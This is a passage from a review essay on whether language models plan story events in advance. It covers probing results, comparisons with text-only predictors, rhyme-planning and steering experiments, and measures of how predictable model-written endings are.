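The probes' scores for predicting the next event were 0.643 for Qwen, 0.656 for Mistral, 0.701 for OLMo and 0.754 for Gemma, against base rates between 0.430 and 0.473. The probes beat the base rate for each of the three labels in every model. The largest gain was for social events in Gemma's stories, where the score was 0.673 and the base rate was 0.283. In Mistral's stories, the score for social events was only 0.402, with a base rate of 0.246. Differences between models are hard to interpret because each model's probes were tested on that model's own stories, and the mix of events varied between models.

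The probes also beat the base rate for at least the next four events in every model, after a correction for the number of horizons tested. The gains shrink with distance, falling in OLMo from 0.229 for the next event to 0.094 for the fourth. Four events is nearly half of an average OLMo story. In Gemma, the gains remain significant up to nine events ahead, about two-thirds of an average story.

The results are less consistent at longer horizons. Qwen's gain is significant up to seven events ahead, not at eight, and again at nine. Mistral's is significant up to four, not at five, and again at six. Predictions far ahead require long stories, so fewer stories can be used. All 100 test stories contribute at four events ahead, but only 12 of OLMo's, 7 of Mistral's and 5 each of Qwen's and Gemma's do at the longest horizon tested.

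Qwen's largest gain, 0.301, is at 18 events ahead, but it comes from six predictions in five stories, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.001 to 0.556. Qwen surely doesn't represent the eighteenth event ahead better than the next one. The stories that remain at such distances are also the longest ones, and the probe can only read their openings. The curves therefore mix the effect of distance with changes in the set of stories, and they don't show a point where the predictive information runs out.

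### The text-only predictors

The base rate is a weak baseline because it ignores the story. For a stronger one, Jung and colleagues gave the text up to the same point to an embedding model, which turns a passage into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning. In one version they embedded all of this text at once, and in the other they split it at the ends of events, embedded each piece and averaged the results. They then trained the same kind of linear classifier on these numbers, using the same stories and labels.

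They also tried three other text-only predictors. One used the last three sentences, one used weighted counts of words and word pairs, and one used only the length of the text so far. The table gives the scores for predicting the next event.

| Predictor | OLMo | Qwen | Gemma | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | 0.701 | 0.643 | 0.754 | 0.656 |
| Whole prefix | 0.572 | 0.575 | 0.673 | 0.575 |
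| Average of pieces | 0.611 | 0.602 | 0.660 | 0.567 |
| Last three sentences | 0.622 | 0.609 | 0.653 | 0.590 |
| Word counts | 0.539 | 0.542 | 0.608 | 0.528 |
| Length | 0.541 | 0.520 | 0.590 | 0.513 |
| Base rate | 0.472 | 0.430 | 0.473 | 0.466 |

The activations predicted the next kind of event better than both main text predictors in all four models. Their lead over the better of the two was 0.041 for Qwen, 0.081 for Gemma and Mistral, and 0.090 for OLMo, and every comparison was statistically significant. But the text alone accounts for most of the improvement over the base rate, from about 57% for Mistral to 81% for Qwen. In three of the models, the last three sentences predicted it better than either main text predictor, which reduces the activations' lead to 0.079 for OLMo, 0.066 for Mistral and 0.034 for Qwen.

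Length predicts the next kind of event surprisingly well in Gemma's stories. A predictor that uses only the number of sentences and tokens written so far achieves about two-fifths of the probe's gain over the base rate. Gemma presumably tends to put certain kinds of events at certain stages of a story, so a probe would beat the base rate even if the activation it read carried little more than the position in the text.

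The activations have a clear advantage only in predicting the next event. For each horizon, the table below shows the probe's gain over the base rate, then its lead over the better of the two main text predictors.

| Model | 1 event ahead | 2 events | 3 events | 4 events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo | 0.229 / 0.090 | 0.141 / 0.027 | 0.120 / 0.027 | 0.094 / 0.026 |
| Qwen | 0.213 / 0.041 | 0.158 / 0.016 | 0.139 / 0.008 | 0.102 / −0.017 |
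| Gemma | 0.282 / 0.081 | 0.215 / 0.012 | 0.181 / −0.014 | 0.160 / −0.022 |
| Mistral | 0.190 / 0.081 | 0.112 / 0.008 | 0.091 / −0.014 | 0.075 / −0.019 |

No lead at two or more events ahead is significant against both text predictors. OLMo may be a partial exception, since the confidence intervals for its leads at two and three events ahead only just include zero, and more test stories might confirm a small advantage. In Gemma and Mistral, the text predictors are slightly ahead from the third event to the eighth, by at most 0.043 in Gemma (at six events ahead) and 0.057 in Mistral (at five).

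The text may beat the activations because a linear probe can use only information that is easy to read. The activation at the end of a sentence contains all the information in the text, but it mainly has to help the model continue from there. An embedding is meant to summarise the whole passage, so the general drift of a story may be easier to read from it.

### Why later events are predictable from the text

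Suppose half of a model's stories are about siblings fighting over an inheritance, and half are about a lighthouse keeper who lives alone. In the sibling stories each event has a 50% chance of being social, and in the lighthouse stories 10%, whatever happened before. The base rate is 30%. A predictor that can only tell the two kinds of story apart ranks all the sibling stories first. It finds five-sixths of the social events there with a precision of 0.5, and the remaining sixth at an overall precision of 0.3:

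$$\mathrm{AP} = \tfrac{5}{6} \times 0.5 + \tfrac{1}{6} \times 0.3 \approx 0.47.$$

That is a gain of 0.17 over the base rate, about what the probes achieved two to four events ahead in the better cases. The gain would be the same for any number of events ahead, and, as in the forest and pond example, anyone who had read the opening could predict as well.

Real stories contain clues about later events as well as about their characters. If one sibling has secretly sold the farm, a quarrel is likely sooner or later, and both the activations and the text contain that clue. Jung and colleagues similarly suggest that characters' states, relationships and unresolved conflicts make some kinds of later events more likely without determining which will occur.

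The text may leave open whether the quarrel breaks out in the very next event, even when the model's activations already favor one outcome. That would explain why the probes have a clear lead only when predicting the next event. This lead is the best evidence so far that activations contain information about a story's immediate future that is hard to get from the text.

Even this lead need not reflect a plan for the event. At the end of a sentence, the model has to predict how the next one might start. If the likely next words are "Her brother", a social event is more probable, and a probe could pick this up without any representation of the event itself. The average event is some 60 words away, which makes this shortcut less direct but doesn't remove it. Jung and colleagues acknowledge the general problem, using a distinction they credit to Wu and colleagues (2024) between pre-caching, where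 a model computes something now because it will be useful later, and breadcrumbs, where the features it needs for the current token happen to be informative about later ones too. Jung and colleagues' probes can't distinguish the two. A text-only predictor that also saw the next few words of the story would show how much of the lead comes from the coming sentence.

A better text-based predictor might also close the gap. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result for a different question, whether a model will answer correctly. After 48 tokens of the model's reasoning, its activations predicted this with a score of about 0.76, where 0.5 is chance, while a classifier using word counts from the same text scored 0.64. A language model fine-tuned to read that text predicted better than the word-count classifier, and the paper concludes that the activations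 don't beat every predictor that uses the visible text.

One could run Gemma on OLMo's stories and train the same probes on Gemma's activations. Because Gemma did not write the stories, it would count as a text-only predictor, and a much more capable one than a linear classifier on embeddings. If OLMo's own activations still predicted the next event better, it would be harder to attribute the difference to how well each model processes the text.

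A horizon measures how far ahead a prediction reaches, not how early in the story one can make it. Jung and colleagues also broke their results down by position in the story, but their comparison of activations with text could not have produced a significant result there. It involved 1,300 tests, and with 10,000 random resamples per test, the smallest possible p-value was too large to pass the correction for multiple tests. They therefore report this breakdown only as a description. It remains unclear whether the activations' advantage over text is already present after the first event or emerges as the plot develops.

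### Planning horizons outside fiction

Short horizons also appear in studies of chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained probes on 12 sets of problems to predict the final answer from activations throughout the reasoning. One problem was parity, which asks whether a certain digit occurs an even or odd number of times in a sequence. While the model was counting, the probes did no better than chance. Their accuracy jumped only when the model reached the last digit, to 0.97 for a small model trained on these tasks and 0.94 for the general-purpose Qwen3-32B.

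On questions about common sense and general knowledge, the probes did find an early signal, but predictions from it were less accurate than the model's answers when it had to respond without reasoning. Xu and colleagues describe the signal as a rough impression of the answer, not the result of a reasoning plan. They also found that activations at the start predicted the length of the reasoning well on parity problems, but mostly because longer sequences take longer to count and the prompt shows their length.

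The parity results resemble the story results in that broad features are predictable early and precise ones late. But a parity problem has an answer that the model must work out, and it seems unable to do so without counting. Choosing a murderer requires no such calculation, so a model could do it on the first page. Its short horizon on parity problems is therefore weak evidence about what it does in fiction.

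The horizon also depends on the task. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, who studied small models trained to find paths through graphs, also trained some on an artificial grammar. They compressed all the activations from the prefix into a single code $Z_{\text{prefix}}$, and the last-layer activation behind each later token into another code $Z_\tau$. They then measured the mutual information between the two, which is the amount by which knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other:

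$$I(Z_{\text{prefix}}; Z_\tau) = \sum_{a,b} p(a,b)\,\log\frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}.$$

For the grammar, this quantity fell to about a fifth of its initial value after ten tokens. On the path-finding task, it stayed high, and on short paths it was higher for the second intermediate node than for the first. The researchers suggest that the model may work backwards from the goal.

Unlike a probe, this method doesn't train a classifier to predict a chosen label, so it avoids the worry that the classifier computes the label itself. But it has no text-only baseline either. The prompt of a path-finding problem lists all the edges of the graph, which can link early and late activations even if the model hasn't prepared the path in advance. The horizon measurements also cover only these two artificial tasks. Stories may lie between them, since their sentences follow local rules but their plots sometimes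 have to reach a particular outcome.

### No probe of a particular ending

Dong and colleagues came closest to decoding a particular character in advance, with probes that predicted which of four animals a one-sentence continuation would introduce. For whole stories, no published study appears to have decoded a specific ending, the protagonist's identity or a character's fate from a model's activations before the model wrote it. Jung and colleagues don't predict the kind of event that ends a story, because their targets are always a fixed number of events ahead. Their data could be used to test this, by making the labels of each story's last event the target at every earlier point.

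The closest work on recovering the content of longer passages is by Pochinkov and colleagues, who studied explanatory text, not fiction. They took activations from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model at the break between two paragraphs and trained a linear map to turn them into a representation of the next paragraph. A second model then converted that representation into text. The reconstruction was at least in the right general subject area 76% of the time, compared with 4% for text generated without context. Only 3% of reconstructions shared moderately detailed content with the real paragraph. By one measure of similarity, the activations were slightly more useful for reconstructing the paragraph than its first five tokens.

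They also tried to decode an outline of the whole response from the end of the prompt. The decoded outline matched the response's subject at least slightly in 61% of cases, but shared even minimal details with it in only 24%. A prompt usually names its subject, and none of the baselines predicted the outline from the prompt's text, so the 61% may reflect little more than what the prompt requested. In a separate test on Gemma-2-9B, the topic of the second paragraph was barely detectable in the activations until the paragraph break, even though the prompt had specified it. The researchers take this as moderate evidence that the model concentrates on the paragraph it is writing.

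Other work on activations and stories looks at different properties. *Stories in Space* (Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues, 2026) used linear probes to predict how happy or sad a model would rate a story after each sentence, a rating of what has already happened. *Interpreting Narrative Mechanisms in Language Models* (Liu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) identified parts of models whose activity tracks how strongly a text resembles a narrative. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* translated activations into ordinary language, and the translations indicated that Claude Opus 4.6 was planning to rhyme with "rabbit" before it wrote the line. The method read a specific choice in advance, though only of a single word at the end of a couplet.

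Researchers have predicted specific outcomes from the text alone. In *Spoiler Alert* (2026), a model forecasts a story's ending at successive points in the story. In *The Challenge and Reward of Fair Play in Narrative* (2025), a model estimates which of four suspects is the culprit in a generated mystery.

Mysteries of this kind would be a good test for a probe. The model that wrote them had instructions to make the clues point to the wrong suspect until the end, so a predictor that uses only the text should often be wrong. If a probe could identify the real culprit halfway through, that would be much stronger evidence of an early choice than anything in the probing literature so far. But each story has its own suspects, and a probe needs categories that recur across stories. One could number the suspects in order of appearance and train the probe to predict the culprit's number. The probe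 would then have to beat a predictor based on the model's usual choices, because the culprit would be easy to guess if the model usually picked the third suspect.

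## Testing whether the model uses what probes can read

Probes can predict the animal in a coming sentence and the kind of event that comes next, but only an intervention can show whether the model uses that information. Researchers have intervened by changing a model's activations while it writes or by changing how it is trained. Most of these experiments concern single words and rhymes, and only one has steered the events of whole stories.

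### Pre-caching and breadcrumbs

*Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) gives two explanations for why a model's activations might contain information that is useful later in a text. In pre-caching, the model computes something it doesn't need for the next word but can use later, such as the murderer's name while it describes the weather on the first page of a mystery. In the other explanation, called breadcrumbs, a representation of a storm helps the model write "thunder" now and may also happen to help it write about a shipwreck later. A probe could then predict the shipwreck, although the model represented the storm only to describe the weather.

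Ordinary training can produce both. Let $\ell_j$ be the loss at position $j$, meaning the negative log-probability of the token that actually comes next, and let $\theta_i$ be the copy of the model's weights at work at position $i$. (The copies are identical, but treating them as separate shows where each training signal comes from.) Training follows the gradient

$$\nabla_\theta \ell = \sum_i \sum_{j \ge i} \nabla_{\theta_i} \ell_j.$$

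The terms with $j = i$ improve the prediction of the next token. The terms with $j > i$ change what the model computes at position $i$ to improve later predictions, and only these terms reward pre-caching. Wu and colleagues removed the $j > i$ terms to train models they call myopic. A myopic model can still use earlier activations, but its training doesn't reward making them useful for later predictions.

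Models can learn to pre-cache. On an artificial task designed to require it, small models with ordinary training did almost perfectly, while myopic ones did little or no better than always answering zero. On ordinary text the difference was much smaller. A GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters reached an average loss of 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training, so the ordinary model gave the correct token about 13% more probability on average. A model that couldn't look back at earlier tokens had a loss of 5.33. Most of what GPT-2 gains from earlier text therefore seems to come from breadcrumbs. But the benefit of pre-caching grew with size in a second set of models, the largest of which had 2.8 billion parameters.

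Pre-caching mattered more for children's stories. In *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) trained tiny models on TinyStories and got a loss of 2.53 with ordinary training and 3.29 with myopic training. The ordinary models therefore gave the correct token more than twice as much probability as the myopic ones. Part of the contrast with GPT-2 may come from the method. Rofin and colleagues seem to have blocked more of the training signal, because they stopped later tokens from training the weights that prepare earlier activations for attention, which Wu and colleagues had allowed.

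The myopic models represented parts of speech and grammatical relations about as well as the ordinary ones, so simple syntax doesn't require pre-caching. Pre-caching did contribute to one feature related to plot, which tracked how far into the story a passage came. (A feature here is a direction in the activations that stands for some property.)

Rofin and colleagues also tested whether pre-caching explains why future words are readable in Gemma 2, a model with 2 billion parameters. They removed one feature at a time from the activation at position $i$ and measured how much the prediction of each later token changed. Writing $d_j$ for the change in the prediction of token $j$, they computed

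$$Q = \frac{\sum_{j > i+1} d_j}{d_{i+1}}.$$

A high $Q$ means that a feature matters more for later tokens than for the next one, which suggests pre-caching. The researchers then trained linear maps to predict tokens up to five places further ahead and found that the maps relied less on features with a high $Q$. Information about later tokens therefore seemed to come mainly from features that also matter for the next token, as the breadcrumbs hypothesis predicts.

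These experiments cover short distances. Both comparisons of training methods used 64-token passages, shorter than the typical distance between consecutive main events in Jung and colleagues' stories. The experiments don't show whether a large model pre-caches a twist 3,000 words ahead, but they make breadcrumbs a plausible explanation for any successful probe, one that further evidence has to rule out.

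### Forward and backward planning: "an accountant"

Hanna and Ameisen say that a model plans only if one internal representation causes both the later word (forward planning) and the words that prepare for it (backward planning).

Their example is the prompt "Someone who handles financial records is", which a model should continue with "an accountant". Choosing "an" over "a" depends on the next word starting with a vowel. If a representation of "accountant" is active at the word "is", and causes the model to write first "an" and then "accountant", it meets both conditions. By contrast, a model might represent "Austin" as soon as it reads "The capital of Texas". That could be forward planning, but the model would write "is" next whatever the capital was called, so "Austin" doesn't affect the words before it.

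Planning in this sense doesn't require pre-caching. The model needs "accountant" to choose the next word, so the representation is useful immediately and could equally be a breadcrumb. Wu and colleagues classify a representation by why training produced it, and Hanna and Ameisen by what it does, so evidence for breadcrumbs doesn't rule out planning, at least over a word or two. A comment on *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, a post about Anthropic's research, uses "An astronomer" to make a similar point, that working out the word after next can help a model predict the next one.

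Hanna and Ameisen looked for such representations in five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They used transcoders, auxiliary networks that re-express part of each layer's computation as a long list of features. Only a few features are active at a time, and each ideally stands for one concept. The researchers identified a feature's meaning from the texts that activate it most and the words it makes more likely.

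The models had to complete 458 descriptions of professions and objects, 105 of which called for "an". The two smallest models always chose "a". The models with 4 and 8 billion parameters sometimes chose "an" correctly, and the 14-billion-parameter model did so in more than 80% of cases. Switching off the features for the planned word made the models less likely to write "an" where they had got it right. Multiplying the same features by five made "an" much more likely where the models had got it wrong, but multiplying randomly chosen features didn't help. Neither change to the planned word's features had much effect on examples that called for "a", which the models tend to write by default.

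Features for "accountant" might promote "an" without any planning, simply because they resemble the model's representation of "an". To test this, Hanna and Ameisen boosted the features for the planned word while holding all other features fixed. The effect was much weaker, so the planned word's features must act partly through later ones, such as those that promote "an".

A second task shows that a model can have information without using it. The models read that there were 2 cats and 1 went away, and had to continue "Now, there" with "is" or "are". The smaller ones could work out the number but often didn't use it to choose the verb, writing sentences like "there are 1 dog". The 4-billion-parameter model did slightly worse than chance when the answer was "is", while those with 8 billion or more were always right.

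The ability doesn't extend to every similar case. In Spanish, where models had to choose "el" or "la" before a noun, even the larger ones often failed to choose "la". They had few features representing the coming noun, and changing these had little effect. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that models learn to plan piecemeal, in cases common enough to matter during training. If they are right, planning "an accountant" is weak evidence that the same model plans a character or an ending.

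### Rhyming couplets

Rhyming verse can be used to test whether a model plans a word a whole line ahead. The best-known result is from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), which studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model made by Anthropic. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers found a feature for "rabbit" that was active before the model wrote the second line. When they changed the planned word inside the model, both the rhyme and the words leading up to it changed. This result meets both of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions and is still one of the clearest cases of a language model choosing a particular word well in advance.

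Hanna and Ameisen looked for the same behaviour in Qwen-3 and mostly didn't find it. They gave the five models 985 first lines, and the largest produced a proper rhyme about 60% of the time, or 80% if matching vowels counted. But the models usually started the second line with little preparation. Features that signal the approaching end of a line became active after several words and caused the model to retrieve the sound it had to match from the end of the first line.

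At the end of the first line, the researchers then suppressed the features for the original rhyme and boosted those for a different one. The larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which shows forward planning. The intervention also changed the words before the rhyme, and in the models with 8 and 14 billion parameters it changed them more than random sampling did.

To test whether these changes prepared for the new rhyme, Hanna and Ameisen removed the last word from both the original and the altered second line, and had the steered model complete each. The model was no better at finding the new rhyme from the altered line than from the original, which suggests that the changes had not made the line suit that rhyme better. When the researchers stopped steering, the model often returned to the old rhyme even after the altered words.

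Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) call implicit planning a universal mechanism in *What's the Plan?*. Across many models, they steered at the end of one line to change the rhyme in the next, and the words leading up to the rhyme changed too. Hanna and Ameisen's test complicates these results because it shows that such changes need not amount to backward planning. The location of the intervention also matters, because the last word of the first line is part of the prompt and already determines which words would rhyme.

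In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) used activation patching to test the last word of a line and the line break after it separately. They ran a model on pairs of prompts, such as one ending in "She felt a sudden sense of fright," and one ending in "She felt a sudden sense of fear,". They then copied an activation from the "fear" run into the same position and layer of the "fright" run and checked which rhyme the model wrote. In one successful case, the model rhymed with "fear", continuing "and hoped that someone would appear".

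Their probes could predict the rhyming word from the line break in all three model families they studied (Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3). The signal was strongest in the largest models. Patching gave a very different result. The table shows how often the rhyme switched when they replaced every layer's activations at one position.

| Model | Last word replaced | Line break replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
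| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

Replacing every layer at the last word has the same effect as changing "fright" to "fear" in the prompt, so the high figures in that column show only that the models rhyme with the word they have read. The line break is more informative because it has no rhyme of its own. Only Gemma-3-27B depends on what it has stored there. The other models get the rhyme from the last word when they produce the rhyming word, although a probe can also read it at the line break. Similarly, in the animal experiment, a swap at the end of the prompt rarely changed the animal, although probes could predict it from there.

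Patching Gemma-3-27B one layer at a time showed where the effect shifts from the last word to the line break. Replacing the last word's activation worked in the early layers and stopped working around layer 30 of 62, just as replacing the line break's activation began to work. The effect at the line break peaked at 63% in layer 33. This estimate uses only five pairs of prompts, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 48% to 78%, but no other model came close.

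Ma and Rui traced most of the transfer to five attention heads, the units that move information between positions. Copying only what these heads carried from the last word to the line break switched the rhyme 57% of the time. Copying from randomly chosen heads had no effect, so the switch doesn't look like a side effect of disturbing the model.

The experiment measured only the rhyme at the end of the line. It shows that Gemma-3-27B stores a sound in advance and uses it, but not that the model has chosen a particular word or that the words before the rhyme prepare for it. Size alone can't explain why this model is different, because the Llama model is more than twice as large.

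### Steering prose towards a chosen word

Couplets make planning easier because the prompt contains the sound that the last word must match. Most stories have no such rule for what comes next. Hanna and Ameisen came closer to storytelling by testing whether a representation of a later word could shape ordinary prose.

While analysing couplets, they had found some features that promote a specific word, such as "night", shortly before the model writes it. They boosted these features to three, five or seven times their usual strength while the model continued fragments of TinyStories sentences. They checked whether the continuation contained the chosen word, whether the text was coherent up to that word, and whether the preceding words had changed to fit it.

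After a fragment about a girl named Mia who went for a walk, the model normally wrote "She saw a cat and started to follow it". With the feature for "night" boosted, it wrote "She saw a cat in the night". In another case, boosting "dream" gave a boy "a recurring dream". The words "in the" and "recurring" lead naturally to "night" and "dream", as they should if the model plans backward.

Larger models produced the chosen word more often, and when the result was coherent, they were more likely to have adapted the words before it. But even the 14-billion-parameter model met all three criteria in only 10% of cases. Strong steering often made a model repeat the word or put it where it didn't fit. Judging the adaptations was partly subjective, since the researchers checked 100 examples per model by hand.

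The successful cases mostly involve short phrases. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that the features may promote familiar word sequences that end in the chosen word. A model that writes "in the" to lead up to "night" has prepared two words ahead, but introducing a lighthouse so that a ship can later miss its signal would require preparing many sentences ahead. The researchers also supplied the goal themselves, so the experiment shows that a model can sometimes work towards a word, not that it normally does so when writing a story.

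### Steering the events of whole stories

Jung and colleagues tried to change the plot itself, using one of their probes for the next event. They chose the probe for social events (those that change relationships) and turned its weights into a direction in the activations. During generation they added a multiple of this direction at a single layer:

$$x \leftarrow x + \alpha v, \qquad v = \frac{w \oslash \sigma}{\lVert w \oslash \sigma \rVert_2}.$$

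Here $x$ is the activation and $w$ contains the probe's weights. The probe was trained on activations rescaled to have equal spread in every dimension, so dividing each weight by its dimension's original spread $\sigma$ converts the direction back to the model's units. The denominator gives $v$ a length of 1. A positive $\alpha$ should produce more social events and a negative one fewer.

A steering strength of $\alpha = 1$ shifts the value along $v$ by one standard deviation, measured across stories at the end of the first event. The researchers tested strengths from 1 to 32. They steered at every token from the last token of the usual prompt to the end of the story.

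For OLMo, they generated 100 stories per condition at each strength, using the same random seeds for the steered and unsteered versions. As a further control, they steered with a random direction perpendicular to $v$. GPT-6 Sol then labelled the events without being told how each story had been steered. The main measure was the average share of a story's events that were social, counting stories with no events as zero.

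| Strength | Steering towards social events | Steering away from social events |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.4 points | +1.1 points |
| 2 | +1.6 | −2.4 |
| 4 | +5.9 | −5.6 |
| 8 | +3.6 | −13.7 |
| 16 | +17.1 | −24.4 |
| 32 | +26.1 | −32.7 |

Changes are in percentage points compared with no steering. The effects were statistically significant in both directions only at strengths 16 and 32. At strength 16, the average number of social events per story rose from 3.6 to 4.6 with positive steering and fell to 1.4 with negative steering, so the change in the share doesn't just reflect a loss of other events.

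Steering along the random direction also lowered the share of social events, by 6.6 points at strength 16 and 7.8 points at strength 32. Some of the fall under negative steering may therefore come simply from disturbing the model. Relative to the random direction, positive steering along the probe's direction raised the share by 23.7 points at strength 16 and 33.9 points at strength 32, while negative steering lowered it by 17.8 and 24.9 points. The probe's direction clearly had an effect that this random one did not, though a single random direction is a limited control.

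Steering also affected kinds of events it didn't target. At strength 16, pushing towards social events reduced the share of internal events by 7.0 points and of world-state events by 9.8 points. An event can have more than one label, so a rise in social events wouldn't automatically lower the other shares. Pushing away from social events raised the share of internal events by 11.6 points.

At strength 32, some stories were also worse. Of the 100 stories steered towards social events, GPT-6 Sol flagged 8 for disruptive repetition and 5 for breaking down as narratives, and 7 had no events at all. (A story could fall into more than one group.) The average number of events per story fell from 9.1 to 6.6. At strength 16, no stories steered towards social events broke down, but 3 of those steered away from them did.

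Gemma responded differently to steering, although its next social event was about as easy to predict as OLMo's. In a pilot with 30 stories per condition, steering had no detectable effect at strengths 1 to 4. At strength 8, steering in either direction reduced the share of social events, and most of the stories broke down. At 16 and 32, every steered story broke down and none contained any events.

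A direction that predicts social events well can therefore be useless for producing them. Gemma may still use information about coming events, because the researchers may have chosen the wrong layer or the wrong way to intervene, or the model might use a different direction from the one that predicts them best.

### What steering throughout a story leaves open

The OLMo result shows that adding $v$ causes the model to write more social events, but not that the unperturbed model uses $v$ to decide which event comes next.

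Suppose the probe predicts social events by detecting that two characters are talking. Adding the probe's direction at every token would produce more conversations, which often lead to quarrels and reconciliations. The share of social events would rise even if the model had never represented a coming quarrel. The direction would be a breadcrumb that helps the model write dialogue. Asking for a story about a family would probably have a similar effect.

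The intervention also acts at every step of the story. It can change the characters and setting in the opening lines, and the model then continues from that text. A quarrel in the tenth paragraph might come from the steering applied just before it, or from a rivalry that the steering introduced in the first paragraph. Averages over whole stories can't distinguish between these two causes.

The strengths also raise doubts about whether the model naturally uses what the probes read. Shifts of one or two standard deviations, about the size of ordinary differences between stories, at least at the end of the first event, had no clear effect even when applied at every token. A small effect could have gone undetected, since the uncertainty at low strengths was about 4 or 5 points either way. Reliable effects in both directions required shifts of 16 or more, and a model pushed that far outside its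 usual range may respond in ways that reveal little about how it normally writes.

Jung and colleagues accept these limits and suggest patching at particular positions as a better test. One could take two stories at the end of an event, one about to continue with a betrayal and the other with a flood, and copy the activation from the first into the second. If a betrayal or another social event followed more often than when the activation came from another flood story, the activation would have influenced the next event. As with the animals, a failure wouldn't rule out that the choice is stored at several positions. Since the activation also contains information about the first story's characters and setting, the test would need many pairs of stories with similar openings.

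Removing information avoids one weakness of steering, because it tests something the model has computed itself. Liu and colleagues switched off the features they had found to track narrative, 2,529 in Gemma-2-2B and 1,211 in Llama-3.1-8B. The models' texts became less like stories, and the effect was larger than with the same number of random features. The models also got worse at choosing the right ending for a four-sentence story, without a comparable loss on science questions. This is good evidence that the models use some of these features when they handle stories. But switching them off also made the models' writing worse in general, and many of the features respond to things like punctuation at the end of a sentence. The experiment removed part of what makes a text a story, but it didn't test whether the model had settled on any particular event.

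## Guessing the ending from an unfinished story

A model can often guess the ending of another model's unfinished story from the words alone, although no probe has yet decoded a particular ending from a model's activations. The guesses show how far the text has narrowed the possible endings at each point. They are harder to interpret as evidence about the model that wrote the story, especially when they are wrong.

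### A hundred guesses after every sentence

In *Spoiler Alert*, Sui, Zhu and colleagues go through finished stories one sentence at a time. At each point, Qwen3-32B reads the text so far and describes in two or three sentences how the story will end. It does this 100 times, starting afresh each time, at a sampling temperature that makes unlikely words more common than usual. A smaller model, Qwen3-8B, acts as the judge. It compares each guess with the actual rest of the story and answers yes or no. The no-rate at position $i$ is the share of guesses that fail:

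$$\text{no-rate}(i) = \frac{1}{100}\sum_{j=1}^{100} \mathbf{1}\big[\text{guess } j \text{ does not match the actual continuation}\big].$$

Suppose two old friends meet on a station platform after years of silence. Of the 100 guesses, 70 predict that they make up and 30 that they part for good. If they part in the end, the no-rate at this point is 0.70. A few sentences later, one friend admits burning the other's manuscript, and 90 of the 100 new guesses predict a parting, so the no-rate falls to 0.10. With only these two positions, the story's mean no-rate would be 0.40. The researchers average over positions between 10% and 99% of the way through a story, and report a separate late no-rate for the last fifth.

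It isn't clear how strict the judge was. The main text describes a strict standard, under which vague similarity of theme is not enough. Under the much looser instructions in the appendix, the judge should accept a guess with similar kinds of events or a matching emotional arc. By the looser standard, "they part sadly" would match many different endings. The no-rate therefore measures how often the forecaster misses the broad outcome, and could be low even if the details were still undecided.

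### Models' stories and *New Yorker* stories

Sui and colleagues compared 320 stories by the ten leading models on EQ-Bench, a creative-writing leaderboard, with 261 stories that *The New Yorker* published between 1945 and 2019. They also included two collections by amateurs. No story was longer than 5,000 words.

| Stories | Mean no-rate | Late no-rate |
|---|---|---|
| *The New Yorker* | 0.765 | 0.607 |
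| Tell Me a Story (amateur) | 0.693 | 0.311 |
| StoryStar (amateur) | 0.656 | 0.375 |
| Ten leading models | 0.630 | 0.215 |

In the last fifth of a model's story, nearly four guesses in five were right, compared with two in five for stories in *The New Yorker*. The models also resolved their stories' open questions quickly. Within ten positions of a local peak, the no-rate dropped to 23% of that peak on average, compared with 52% in the magazine's stories. In *Steering Readerly Dynamics*, Li, Kapadia and colleagues (2026) noticed a similar pattern in comedy. Without special guidance, a language model continuing a stand-up routine put a punchline in nearly every passage, while human comedians alternated between set-ups and punchlines.

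Story length explains much of the size of the late gap. The *New Yorker* stories averaged 3,365 words and the models' stories 1,367. Among stories of roughly 1,070 to 1,790 words, the late no-rate was 0.325 for the magazine and 0.222 for the models. Above 3,125 words, the rates were 0.687 and 0.307, but only five of the models' stories were that long. Weighting the gap in each length band by the number of models' stories in it reduces the overall gap from 0.39 to about 0.16. Length doesn't explain why the magazine's stories were less predictable late on, since this was true in every band.

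Human and AI stories also end differently. *StoryScope* (2026), a comparison of human and AI fiction, found that AI stories have tighter causal chains and fewer loose ends, while human authors are more comfortable with ambiguous endings. An ambiguous ending is hard to guess even for a reader who understands where the story is going. In John Updike's "Snowing in Greenwich Village", a husband walks an attractive guest home and nothing happens between them. With 91% of the text revealed, 45 of the 100 guesses still failed to match the ending.

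Sui and colleagues also had two other models rate how varied each set of 100 guesses was. One gave the guesses for *New Yorker* stories an average of 3.04 out of 5 and those for the models' stories 2.98. The other gave both 3.92. The researchers conclude that the models' stories constrain more tightly where they can go. But in that case one would expect the guesses about them to be less varied. Equally varied guesses that hit more often suggest a different explanation, that models end their stories in ways another language model tends to expect. (The ratings may also be too coarse to show a real difference in variety.)

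### Checking the judge against people

The researchers ran two checks with human readers on the same six model-written stories. In one, five humanities scholars rated how well each story kept up its tension. Stories with a higher no-rate tended to get higher ratings (rank correlation 0.66), but with six stories a correlation that large could easily be chance ($p = 0.16$).

In the other, three of the scholars repeated the judge's task on 600 guesses, with two people assessing each guess. The two people agreed on 423 guesses (70.5%), and the judge gave the same verdict as they did on 68.3% of those. The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because the judge's covers only the clearer cases. On all the guesses, the judge agreed with an individual reader about 63% of the time. Tossing a coin would have scored 50%, because the researchers chose equal numbers of guesses that the judge had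 accepted and rejected.

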